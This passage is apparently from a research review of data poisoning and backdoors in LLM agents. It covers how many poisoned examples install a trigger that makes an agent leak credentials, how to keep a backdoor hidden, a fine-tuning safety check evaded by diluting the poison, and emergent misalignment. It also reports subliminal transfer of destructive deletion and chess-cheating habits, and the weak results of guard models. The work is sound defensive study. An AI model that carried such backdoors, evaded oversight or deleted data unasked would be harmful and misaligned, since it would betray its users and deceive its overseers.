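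This comparison has a weakness, because the larger models also had more clean data. If large models learn poison faster and clean data dilutes it, the two effects could cancel out. The fine-tuning experiments are a better test of dilution, since they keep the model the same. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

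$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

$n$ is the dataset size and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit equally well, so these numbers are only rough.

The result was similar for the older GPT-3.5 when the attack aimed to make the model answer in German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

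The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the developer trains the same way each time. In the GPT-3.5 tests, raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 cut the number from 90 to 20. Poison spread throughout the Llama training worked best, while the effect of poison placed entirely at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed.

The toy model with two adjustable numbers may explain why diluting the poison with clean data has so little effect. Clean examples only lower $b$, and they do so more and more slowly, so using 100 times as much clean data lowers it by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If $b$ would otherwise have been $-7$, the poison now has to raise $w$ to 11.6 instead of 7 to make the payload 50% likely, which takes only about two thirds more poison.

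### The number for an agent

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea from *Sleeper Cell* on a tool-using agent in their follow-up, *SilentCall*. They ran 161 fine-tunings of Qwen3-4B, varying the number of clean and poisoned conversations. As before, the trigger was a date and the payload was a command that leaks credentials. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued this command in at least 90% of triggered tests.

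No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000. This is good evidence that poisoning a large share of the data isn't enough by itself. It is weaker evidence that clean data doesn't dilute the poison, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 conversations.

The share of poisoned conversations did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When they made up at most half of the data, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the backdoor behavior on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they made up more than half, only 7 of 27 models did. An attacker therefore needs enough poison to install the backdoor and enough clean data to teach the model not to use it without the trigger.

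Far fewer examples can be enough for a narrower task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that screened prompts, labelling each as an attack or harmless. The trigger made the model label an attack as harmless. Adding 15 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones gave an average attack success rate of 31%, adding 20 gave 73%, and adding 24 gave 94%.

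| Study | What the model had to learn | Poisoned items | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, fine-tuning | One wrong label | 10 | 2% |
| | | 25 | 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning | A tool call that leaks data | 40 | 0% |
| | | 100 | 97% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | An extra command after a certain date | Under 750 | Never reached 90% |
| | | About 1,000 | Often reached 90% |
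| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| | | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | A download command | 2,500 | 1.4% within 32 attempts |
| | | About 500,000 | 10.5% or 92.7% within 32 attempts, depending on the trigger |

Harder payloads may partly explain why some agents in the table needed more poison, but the training also differed. The service desk agents learned from a long block of official-looking text, and training updated all their weights. The agent in *SilentCall* had to notice a change of year, and the researchers trained only an adapter.

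Near the threshold, attack success also depends on chance. In one set of four *SilentCall* runs that differed only in their random seed, attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer could not have told from the loss which of the four models was dangerous.

### Why agent actions have needed more documents in pretraining

The gap between 250 documents and 500,000 is partly due to document length. Judging from the poison rates they give, Hu and colleagues planted documents that averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' five failed runs with 250 documents contained about as much poisoned text as 30 of the longer documents. Those failures aren't surprising, since 100 of the longer documents weren't enough even to make a model produce gibberish.

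Length can't explain everything, though. The run with 2,500 short documents had slightly more poisoned text than the run with 250 long ones, but the agent produced the payload on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

Much of the difference probably comes from the payload. Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, but to run the attacker's script, a model has to write a working command with exactly the right address. The gibberish models were also tested on much the same kind of text as they were trained on, while the agents had to turn a rule they had read in ordinary prose into an action, in a conversation format they only learned later.

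Souly and colleagues also measured success straight after pretraining, while the other team measured it after three stages of clean training. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch to German. Training it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers then cut attack success almost to zero. Those examples directly opposed the backdoor's behavior, which ordinary clean data might not do. Still, 250 documents might not have been enough if the gibberish backdoor had also had to survive later training.

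Neither team tried both payloads in the same training pipeline, so it's impossible to say how much each difference contributes. It is also unclear whether the number of documents needed for an agent backdoor stays constant as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger, and gave the smaller models less clean text. The 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion one and 0.8% for the 4-billion one, so it did not consistently rise or fall with model size or the share of poison. Each rate comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs in the main experiments.

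This makes it very uncertain how many pages an attacker would need to poison an agent through web comments. Graf and colleagues estimated 190,000 pages, assuming that 250 poisoned documents would be enough. At the same inclusion rate, placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million pages. Even 190,000 may be too low, since the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words and 250 of them would contain far less text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

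### Do larger models learn poison faster?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. They trained each model on datasets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. They tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, with vulnerable code as the payload and 2025 as the trigger year.

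Another model scored the results from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much each score rose during training. To estimate the effect of size, they regressed these increases on the logarithm of the number of parameters. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger had a score increase about 0.15 greater for harmful answers and 0.09 greater for political bias. The estimated difference for the backdoor was about 0.06, which could easily have been chance ($p = 0.13$).

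So the evidence is weakest for the one kind of poison that had a trigger. The result for harmful answers may also be inflated, because the score depended partly on how specific and convincing the answers were. A larger model that had learned to comply to the same degree could score higher just by writing better answers. This objection seems less serious for political bias.

In the Gemma 2 family, larger models appeared to learn less from the poison, the reverse of the general trend. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of this reversal at the end of training above 95% for harmful answers and political bias, but at only 64% for the backdoor. The smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not have been especially resistant. When the researchers excluded Gemma 2, the general trend was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison at the end of training.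 But they excluded it after seeing that it was an exception, which makes the result less convincing.

For agents, the most direct comparison comes from Boisvert and colleagues, who trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the service desk data with 200 poisoned sessions, a rate of 5%:

| Parameters | Task success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.4% | 99.7% |
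| 14 billion | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52.3% | 99.7% |

The smallest model was the hardest to poison. It completed almost as many ordinary tasks as the seven-billion-parameter model, so general incompetence doesn't obviously explain its resistance. But its attack success rate also reached 99.7% at a poison rate of 25%.

Above seven billion parameters, the attack works so well that the table can't show any further effect of size. Researchers would have to train the largest model and the seven-billion-parameter model with 100 sessions or fewer to find out whether the largest needs less poison. The 47% could also be partly luck, given how much the *SilentCall* results varied near their threshold. However, the airline tests also suggest that the smallest model is harder to poison. Even when half the retail data was poisoned, the backdoor carried over to 55% of triggered airline tests in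 the smallest model, compared with 98% in the seven-billion-parameter model.

Lelle found a similar gap between two sizes of the screening model. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against the seven-billion-parameter model and never against the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Some of this gap may come from the adapters. Lelle used rank-16 adapters for both model sizes, and Bowen and colleagues also used rank 16 by default. A larger model has larger weight matrices, so an adapter of the same rank contains more trainable parameters. That could matter, because when Lelle halved the rank for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attack success with 25 poisoned examples fell from 100% to 53%. This explanation doesn't apply to the service desk results, because training updated all of those models' weights.

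Hu and colleagues' larger pretrained agents also had stronger backdoors when the poison rate was 0.1%, whereas the gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every size. Souly and colleagues consider the gibberish result consistent with Bowen and colleagues' findings, because the extra clean data could have offset any tendency of Souly and colleagues' larger models to learn the poison faster.

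Most of these comparisons suggest that small models are harder to poison than large ones, or show no difference. The main exceptions are Gemma 2 and a few noisy single runs. Switching to a three-billion-parameter model would still give the shop little protection, because an attacker could compensate by supplying more bad sessions.

### Are small models more exposed?

Small models could still be at greater risk if poison is more likely to reach them, usually because developers train them on small datasets, rely on many outside suppliers and are less careful in checking what they receive.

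Small datasets are not necessarily easier to poison. If the harm depends on the number of bad sessions rather than their share of the data, 100 of them do about as much harm among a million sessions as among 4,000. A million sessions would probably also come from more people, any one of whom could supply the 100. The shop has the advantage because its 4,000 sessions are few enough that it can read a useful fraction of them.

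The number of times developers train on the same data may matter more. They often make several passes over small datasets, and the service desk models were trained on each poisoned session five times. Souly and colleagues used a single pass in their fine-tuning experiments with Llama. With more passes, an attacker might need fewer poisoned examples, as happens with a higher learning rate, but none of these studies tested repetition separately.

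The number of suppliers is a better reason for concern. The shop might get its base model, an adapter, a teacher and some of its sessions from four different sources, then use a version of the finished model compressed by a fifth. If each had an independent 1% chance of introducing a backdoor (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did so would be about 4.9%. Pallakonda and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who compress and republish popular models, because these people could add a backdoor to copies that many users run. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) points out that a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor even when merged with harmless ones.

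But developers of large models depend on outsiders too, including contractors and everyone who writes on the web. Any difference would have to come from how well each developer checks its suppliers, and there is very little evidence on this. Pallakonda and colleagues write that people check little about downloaded models beyond their benchmark scores, and Lelle writes that people often use adapters after a quick check at most. Both claims are plausible, especially for a small company without a security team, but neither paper measures how often this happens.

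There is some evidence that a large provider did check. When Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024, it disabled versions of GPT-4o that had learned to answer harmful requests. But the check was easy to get around. The service accepted a dataset in which the researchers had altered the poisoned examples and mixed them into harmless data at a rate of 2%. The resulting model refused 4% of harmful requests, compared with 94% for the original model when the same alteration was tried on it. A fair comparison with small teams would need similar tests of what they catch.

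Exposure also depends more on how a team builds its agent than on how many parameters the model has. A bank that trains a three-billion-parameter model on its own carefully checked records may be less exposed than a company that downloads a 70-billion-parameter model and buys its training sessions from strangers. If the shop moved from the seven-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one but kept the same 200 poisoned sessions, the results above suggest that its agent would handle more customer requests correctly and leak customers' details just as reliably.

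## Why can poisoned data change an agent's behaviour in ways nobody planned?

In the experiments so far, attackers mostly succeeded in making the agent take a particular action after a particular trigger. But fine-tuning only makes the actions recorded in the training data more probable, and many different changes to the weights would do that. Some of those changes also affect the agent's behaviour in sessions that look nothing like the poisoned ones.

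Training on narrow data can change a model's behaviour in general. A student model can pick up habits that don't appear in its training traces, and inputs other than the attacker's chosen phrase can trigger the poisoned behaviour. An agent also takes many actions and passes its results to other agents, so even a rare fault has many chances to cause harm.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned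 on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so the small models inside agents can be affected too. It also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and every dataset produced the effect. When a user wanted to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. This matters for agents because a reward is only a number and contains none of the malicious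 text that the model later writes.

More realistic training had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user requested the same insecure code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model had learned from what the examples implied about their author. This result may not hold for smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on both versions and found the opposite pattern, with misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the original version and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version.

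### Personas or similarity?

Wang and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment occurs because the model can already imitate a harmful character, and training on bad advice in one subject makes that character more likely to appear in all of them. They compared GPT-4o before and after such training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

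Nadaf found a similar structure in the Qwen model before any bad training. Blocking it throughout that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the lack of a broader effect isn't surprising. The reverse experiment is more convincing, because adding the structure to the untouched model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This shows that the structure can cause the behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning causes it through the same structure.

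A rival explanation is that what the model learns in training spreads to similar inputs. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. The closer the prompt, the more malicious the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation may be weaker for single prompts. When they instead told a model to act evil, this pattern disappeared, so they argue that emergent misalignment can't be a complete switch to an evil persona. Rewriting advice as code with the same content also cut the misalignment rate substantially.

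These explanations may be compatible. A persona could be what spreads, while similarity to the training data determines where it shows up. The second point is more useful to developers because it helps them decide where to look for the changed behaviour.

### Bad behaviour that hides behind a cue

Poison is usually a small part of a training set, whereas the original experiment used only insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of harmful and harmless data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

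The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. GPT-4.1 trained on the security course material also misbehaved if the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose. The control in the original experiment may therefore have hidden some of the misalignment.

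Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples, and it still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data. The smaller set may have worked partly because the test questions didn't resemble that data.

In effect, these models have unplanned backdoors. Nobody chose "fishing trip" as a trigger, and the harmful answers in the test were unrelated to recipes.

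In late 2025, Betley and other colleagues extended this work in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They also created "inductive backdoors", in which the model infers both the trigger and the payload. In one case, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, so someone could read all the training examples without finding a harmful one. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film takes place, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator.

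*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that several ordinary backdoors share internal features, which seem to switch the model into another mode. Inductive backdoors look more like narrow associations with particular concepts.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answer questions, and most of them are much larger than the online shop's model. It is unclear how far the findings apply to tool calls. If misbehaviour spreads mainly to situations that resemble the training data, an agent that had learned to leak addresses would mostly misbehave in other customer service sessions. The usual test questions about dictators and quick money would then be a poor way to detect the problem.

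### Habits that pass from teacher to student

A teacher model generated the shop's 4,000 sessions, and the student can pick up the teacher's habits even if none of the sessions shows them. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered the results so that only numbers remained. A student fine-tuned on those numbers began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

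It worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher produced numbers for a Qwen student. A short calculation shows why a shared base would help. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$, which includes the fondness for owls. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

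$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different weights, $\Delta$ would have no particular meaning for the student. The calculation covers only one small step, however, and it doesn't say whether the student moves far enough to acquire the trait.

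In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They trained many pairs of small research models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted the runs in which a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. These are some of the results for students trained on numbers:

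| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore happens, but it is usually weak. This helps explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models, in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers.

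Tang and colleagues also partly explain how numbers can carry a preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In three versions of the 160-million-parameter model, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, apparently because the preference had changed how often the teacher produced each number. In the larger OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained, so frequencies can't explain all of the transfer.

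The strongest objection to treating this as a practical danger is that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the rank of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. At rank 32, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

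Calling the effect an "artifact" seems too strong, since Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in their very small model. Its fragility is also less reassuring for agents, because the effect is strongest under the conditions in which they are usually trained and run. Small teams usually train adapters, and an agent normally runs with the same system prompt that appeared in its training sessions.

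### A student that deletes things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran the most relevant test for agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, then collected traces of it doing safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every trace that contained the name of a destructive tool or a word like "remove" or "erase". They then trained a student from the same base model on the remaining traces.

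They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a milder action. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase did not come from the teacher's bias, because students of harmless teachers also became quicker to commit to an action, and one group of them chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials.

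The difference was clearer when the agents could inspect their environment before acting and the software carried out their tool calls. The biased teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students of a teacher trained in the same format to prefer reversible actions. The students almost always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, so the bias they had inherited was a default for unclear cases.

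Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the bias. It might have been the selection of tasks left after filtering, because the filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's traces and almost none of the control teachers'. That selection could have contained a signal that no single trace did. But in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the traces and the bias still transferred.

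The results also varied widely between students. Three students that differed only in their random seed chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials, so a developer who found one student safe would have learned little about the next. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average was 25.5%, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three students fell well below that baseline. This is weak evidence that such habits cross between model families.

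The shop's teacher model wouldn't need to be malicious. If it tended to cancel orders when a customer's request was unclear, the student model might too, even if the shop had removed every cancellation from the data.

It is less clear whether a backdoor can pass to a student this way. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behaviour, though the teacher had learned the rule only moderately well. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had more success with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher that answered in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. The student was trained only on number sequences, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. For names that weren't in the teacher's training data, the rate was 20.2%.

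That student had much richer training data, though. It learned from 90,000 number sequences and from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A shop that runs its own open teacher could train a student this way, but one that buys recorded sessions would normally get only the text. The same paper reports that a tendency to cheat at chess passed through number sequences to a 27-billion-parameter student, which also learned from the teacher's probabilities. That student tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, up from 10.9%.

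An attacker could also use subliminal learning on purpose. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes instructing a teacher model to write favourably about a chosen target, such as a country, then filtering out any detectable reference to the target or fondness for it. The resulting dataset seems to teach only short answers.

### Triggers that grow

Hu and colleagues planted backdoors through pretraining text, and one of their triggers was file paths containing a company's name. Their main tests used paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents, but they also tested paths that did. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with old ones, so it had learned to react to the name rather than to a list of paths.

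In this case the attacker wanted the trigger to spread, but Lelle's screening models show that a trigger can also spread in ways that are hard to foresee. The trigger was a phrase citing one numbered document in a series of internet standards. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with 50 poisoned examples, let through 96% of attacks that began by citing a different document from the series. When the citation had the same form but named another standards body, only 17% got through. The model had learned to respond mainly to the name of the series rather than the form of the citation.

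A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same trigger phrase learned instead to react to the common English word at its start. When a prompt began with that word, the model let through about 90% of attacks, even if the rest of the phrase was nonsense. With other openings, it let through 5%. Presumably, few clean training examples began with that word, so the word alone was a good enough sign that an example was poisoned. Because the word is common, an attacker who had never heard of the backdoor could trigger it by accident.

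More poisoned examples can make a trigger broader as well as stronger. With 15 poisoned examples, the Qwen model let through 25% of attacks after the exact phrase and 16% after similar citations. With 50, the figures were 100% and 96%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and later learns a simpler cue. But a different trigger, made up mostly of common words, didn't extend to any of the other kinds of phrase tested. The choice of phrase and the base model both affect what the model learns, and the attacker may not know the result until after training.

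### Why many backdoors stay precise

Still, accidental activation is very rare in many experiments. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from their test prompts, the payload almost never appeared. Some of those prompts kept all the surrounding text and replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier, so the model wasn't simply reacting to the surrounding text. Syros and colleagues confined a backdoor to one agent program.

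The earlier toy model, in which $b$ sets the payload's general likelihood and $w$ sets the trigger's effect, helps to explain why some poisoned data has broad effects and some has narrow ones. If every training example is bad, raising $b$ is enough to fit them, and the bad behaviour appears everywhere. Clean examples push $b$ down, so the model needs a cue to distinguish the bad examples. But the data may contain several such cues, and the loss contains no information about which one the attacker intended.

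A precise backdoor is therefore most likely when the training set includes many clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones in everything except the trigger. Attackers can create this situation by adding such examples themselves. Broad misbehaviour is more likely when nearly all the fine-tuning data is bad, as in the original insecure code experiment, or when one biased teacher model generated all of it.

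Careless poisoning and accidents probably fall between these cases. In the recipe experiment, only the bad examples contained fish, and the model then misbehaved in conversations about the sea. If all the shop's bad sessions came from one supplier, the cue might be that supplier's usual greeting, or a product that only its customers bought.

Precision also depends on what the tests contain. Lelle's poisoned screeners were about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts, but some of them reacted to a whole series of documents. Only a separate set of near misses revealed this.

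### Small chances over many steps

A chatbot that fails once in 200 answers may seem acceptable. For an agent, that rate applies to each action in a long session. Let $p$ be the chance of a harmful action at one step. The chance that the step is harmless is $1-p$, and if the steps are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. So

$$P(\text{at least one harmful action}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

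With $p = 0.5\%$ and $n = 50$, this is $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or about 22%. Even at 0.06%, the highest rate Hu and colleagues measured without the trigger, the chance would be 3% over 50 actions and 45% over 1,000.

Steps in the same session are rarely independent. They share a customer, a task and most of their input, so harmful actions tend to cluster. Suppose 99% of sessions cause no harm, and in the other 1% each step has a 50% chance of causing harm. The average is still 0.5% per step, but only about 1% of sessions go wrong, compared with 22% if the steps were independent. The payloads in Hu and colleagues' repeated attempts also clustered, though less extremely.

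If each step has the same overall chance $p$ of a harmful action, the chance of at least one lies between $p$ and $np$, whether or not the steps are independent. In this example, that is between 0.5% and 25%. The 22% calculated by assuming independence is close to the top of the range, so the formula is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it, provided that $p$ is right.

But $p$ may well be wrong, because researchers often measure it on short, fresh prompts. In a long session, a trigger that the agent has read stays in its input and can affect every later step. The attacker's server in Zhang and Pei's experiment could repeat the trigger words in each reply for this reason. Testing may also miss a small $p$. If the true rate were 1%, the shop would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful action in 300 independent test steps. At that rate, the chance of at least one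 harmful action over 50 independent steps is 39%.

In the deletion experiment, the students' first substantive action was destructive in 24.9% of episodes, and by the end they had destroyed something in 33.9%. Two independent actions, each with a 24.9% chance of being destructive, would have given 44%. The risk grew as the agents continued, but more slowly than this calculation suggests, perhaps because many episodes needed only one substantive action.

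### From one agent to the next

Many systems have a strong model that plans the work and cheaper models that search files or call tools. The strong model might catch a corrupted helper's mistakes. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested a similar case with Claude Code and Codex in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They planted forged records among genuine ones and asked questions that the genuine records answered. The forgeries had visible flaws, such as a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected.

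When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, the most elaborate forgery misled it on 1 of 180 questions. When it had to rely on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to search, it gave the false answer on 75. It made no errors with a second copy of Opus 5 as the helper, so delegation alone wasn't the cause. Haiku working by itself was wrong on 136 questions, so Opus 5 did prevent some of the errors.

Part of the problem was that the helper, Haiku, reported that the forgery was missing source details in only 96 of 180 cases, although Opus noticed this every time it opened the file. The final answer was wrong in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where Haiku didn't mention the missing details. This omission may not be the whole explanation, since it didn't predict errors with a different forgery.

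In a separate set of simulations, Wang and Mannby used models as aggregators, which combine other agents' reports into one answer. Five aggregators almost never made a particular error on their own, but they repeated it in 751 of 757 trials when a corrupted worker had made it.

These workers had ordinary weights, and the corruption came from planted records or an attacking agent, so the experiments don't measure how often a poisoned model would mislead the rest of a system. But they suggest that a strong model at the top gives little protection if it sees only the worker's report. A poisoned worker that can call tools can also do harm before anyone reads its report.

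The errors in the Claude Code test were also hard to predict. Of the 136 questions that Haiku had got wrong by itself, the combined system got 57 wrong, close to the 56.7 expected if the two sets of errors were unrelated. In Codex, the overlap was somewhat greater than chance. Testing a helper alone may therefore show roughly how often the whole system will fail, but not on which questions.

Agents can pass on goals as well as false facts. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), one agent had a goal in its system prompt and sent messages urging the others to adopt it. Some did, and stopped working on their own tasks. Harmless goals, such as protecting whales, spread in all the models, while harmful ones generally spread less easily, and mainly in Gemini. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents in repeated three-player games drifted towards antisocial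 behaviour even without a planted goal. Competition could account for much of that drift, since the games reward exploiting the other players.

When a behaviour spreads between agents through messages, their weights don't change, so clearing their inputs and memories should stop it. But if a developer has already trained the next model on the saved sessions, that model would have learned from the persuaded agents, as in environment poisoning.

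## Can poisoned data be found before training?

The online shop can inspect its 4,000 sessions before it trains on them. Someone could read a few hundred, and software could check the rest. The available methods make different assumptions about the poison.

| Method | What it looks for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | Duplicates, rare strings, unpredictable text | The poison reads differently from clean data |
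| Guard models | Harmful content or injected instructions | The harm is visible in the item itself |
| Influence methods | Examples that push the model towards a bad behaviour | The developer has an example of that behaviour |
| Training on subsets | Differences between models trained on different parts of the data | The poison works in a subset as it does in the full set |

### Odd text and duplicates

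The filters that need the least compute flag text with high perplexity, or words that appear much more often in the dataset than in a trusted one. They work well against crude poison. In one *Phantom Transfer* test, a word-frequency filter caught every poisoned example in an older dataset that used an invented word as its trigger.

Perplexity filters fail when the poisoned text is easy to predict. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports that poisoned examples had lower average perplexity than clean ones because they repeated the original instruction. Attackers also have little reason to use gibberish, since ordinary prose was a far better trigger in Boisvert and colleagues' web tests.

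Removing near-duplicates might happen to remove some of the poison. Each of Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned web pairs had a clean original in the same dataset, so randomly keeping one of each near-identical pair would have discarded about half the poison. But clean data also contains many near-duplicates, because a teacher often attempts the same task several times, and environment poisoning doesn't necessarily leave a clean original to match.

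An agent's actions have a fixed format, so the shop could list every address to which its 4,000 sessions send data and investigate any it doesn't recognise. This is a better option than looking for odd wording, and it would probably have exposed the service desk attack, where every leak went to the attacker's address. It would miss a payload that uses only approved tools, such as one that issues an improper refund.

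### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to flag unsafe text. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over their poisoned datasets. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate:

| Guard model | Direct poison, web | Direct poison, τ-Bench | Environment poison, web | Environment poison, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
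| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

No guard caught more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned items. Boisvert and colleagues think this is because whether sending data to an outside service is harmful depends on whether the customer's request calls for it, and a guard that judges one step at a time can't detect that.

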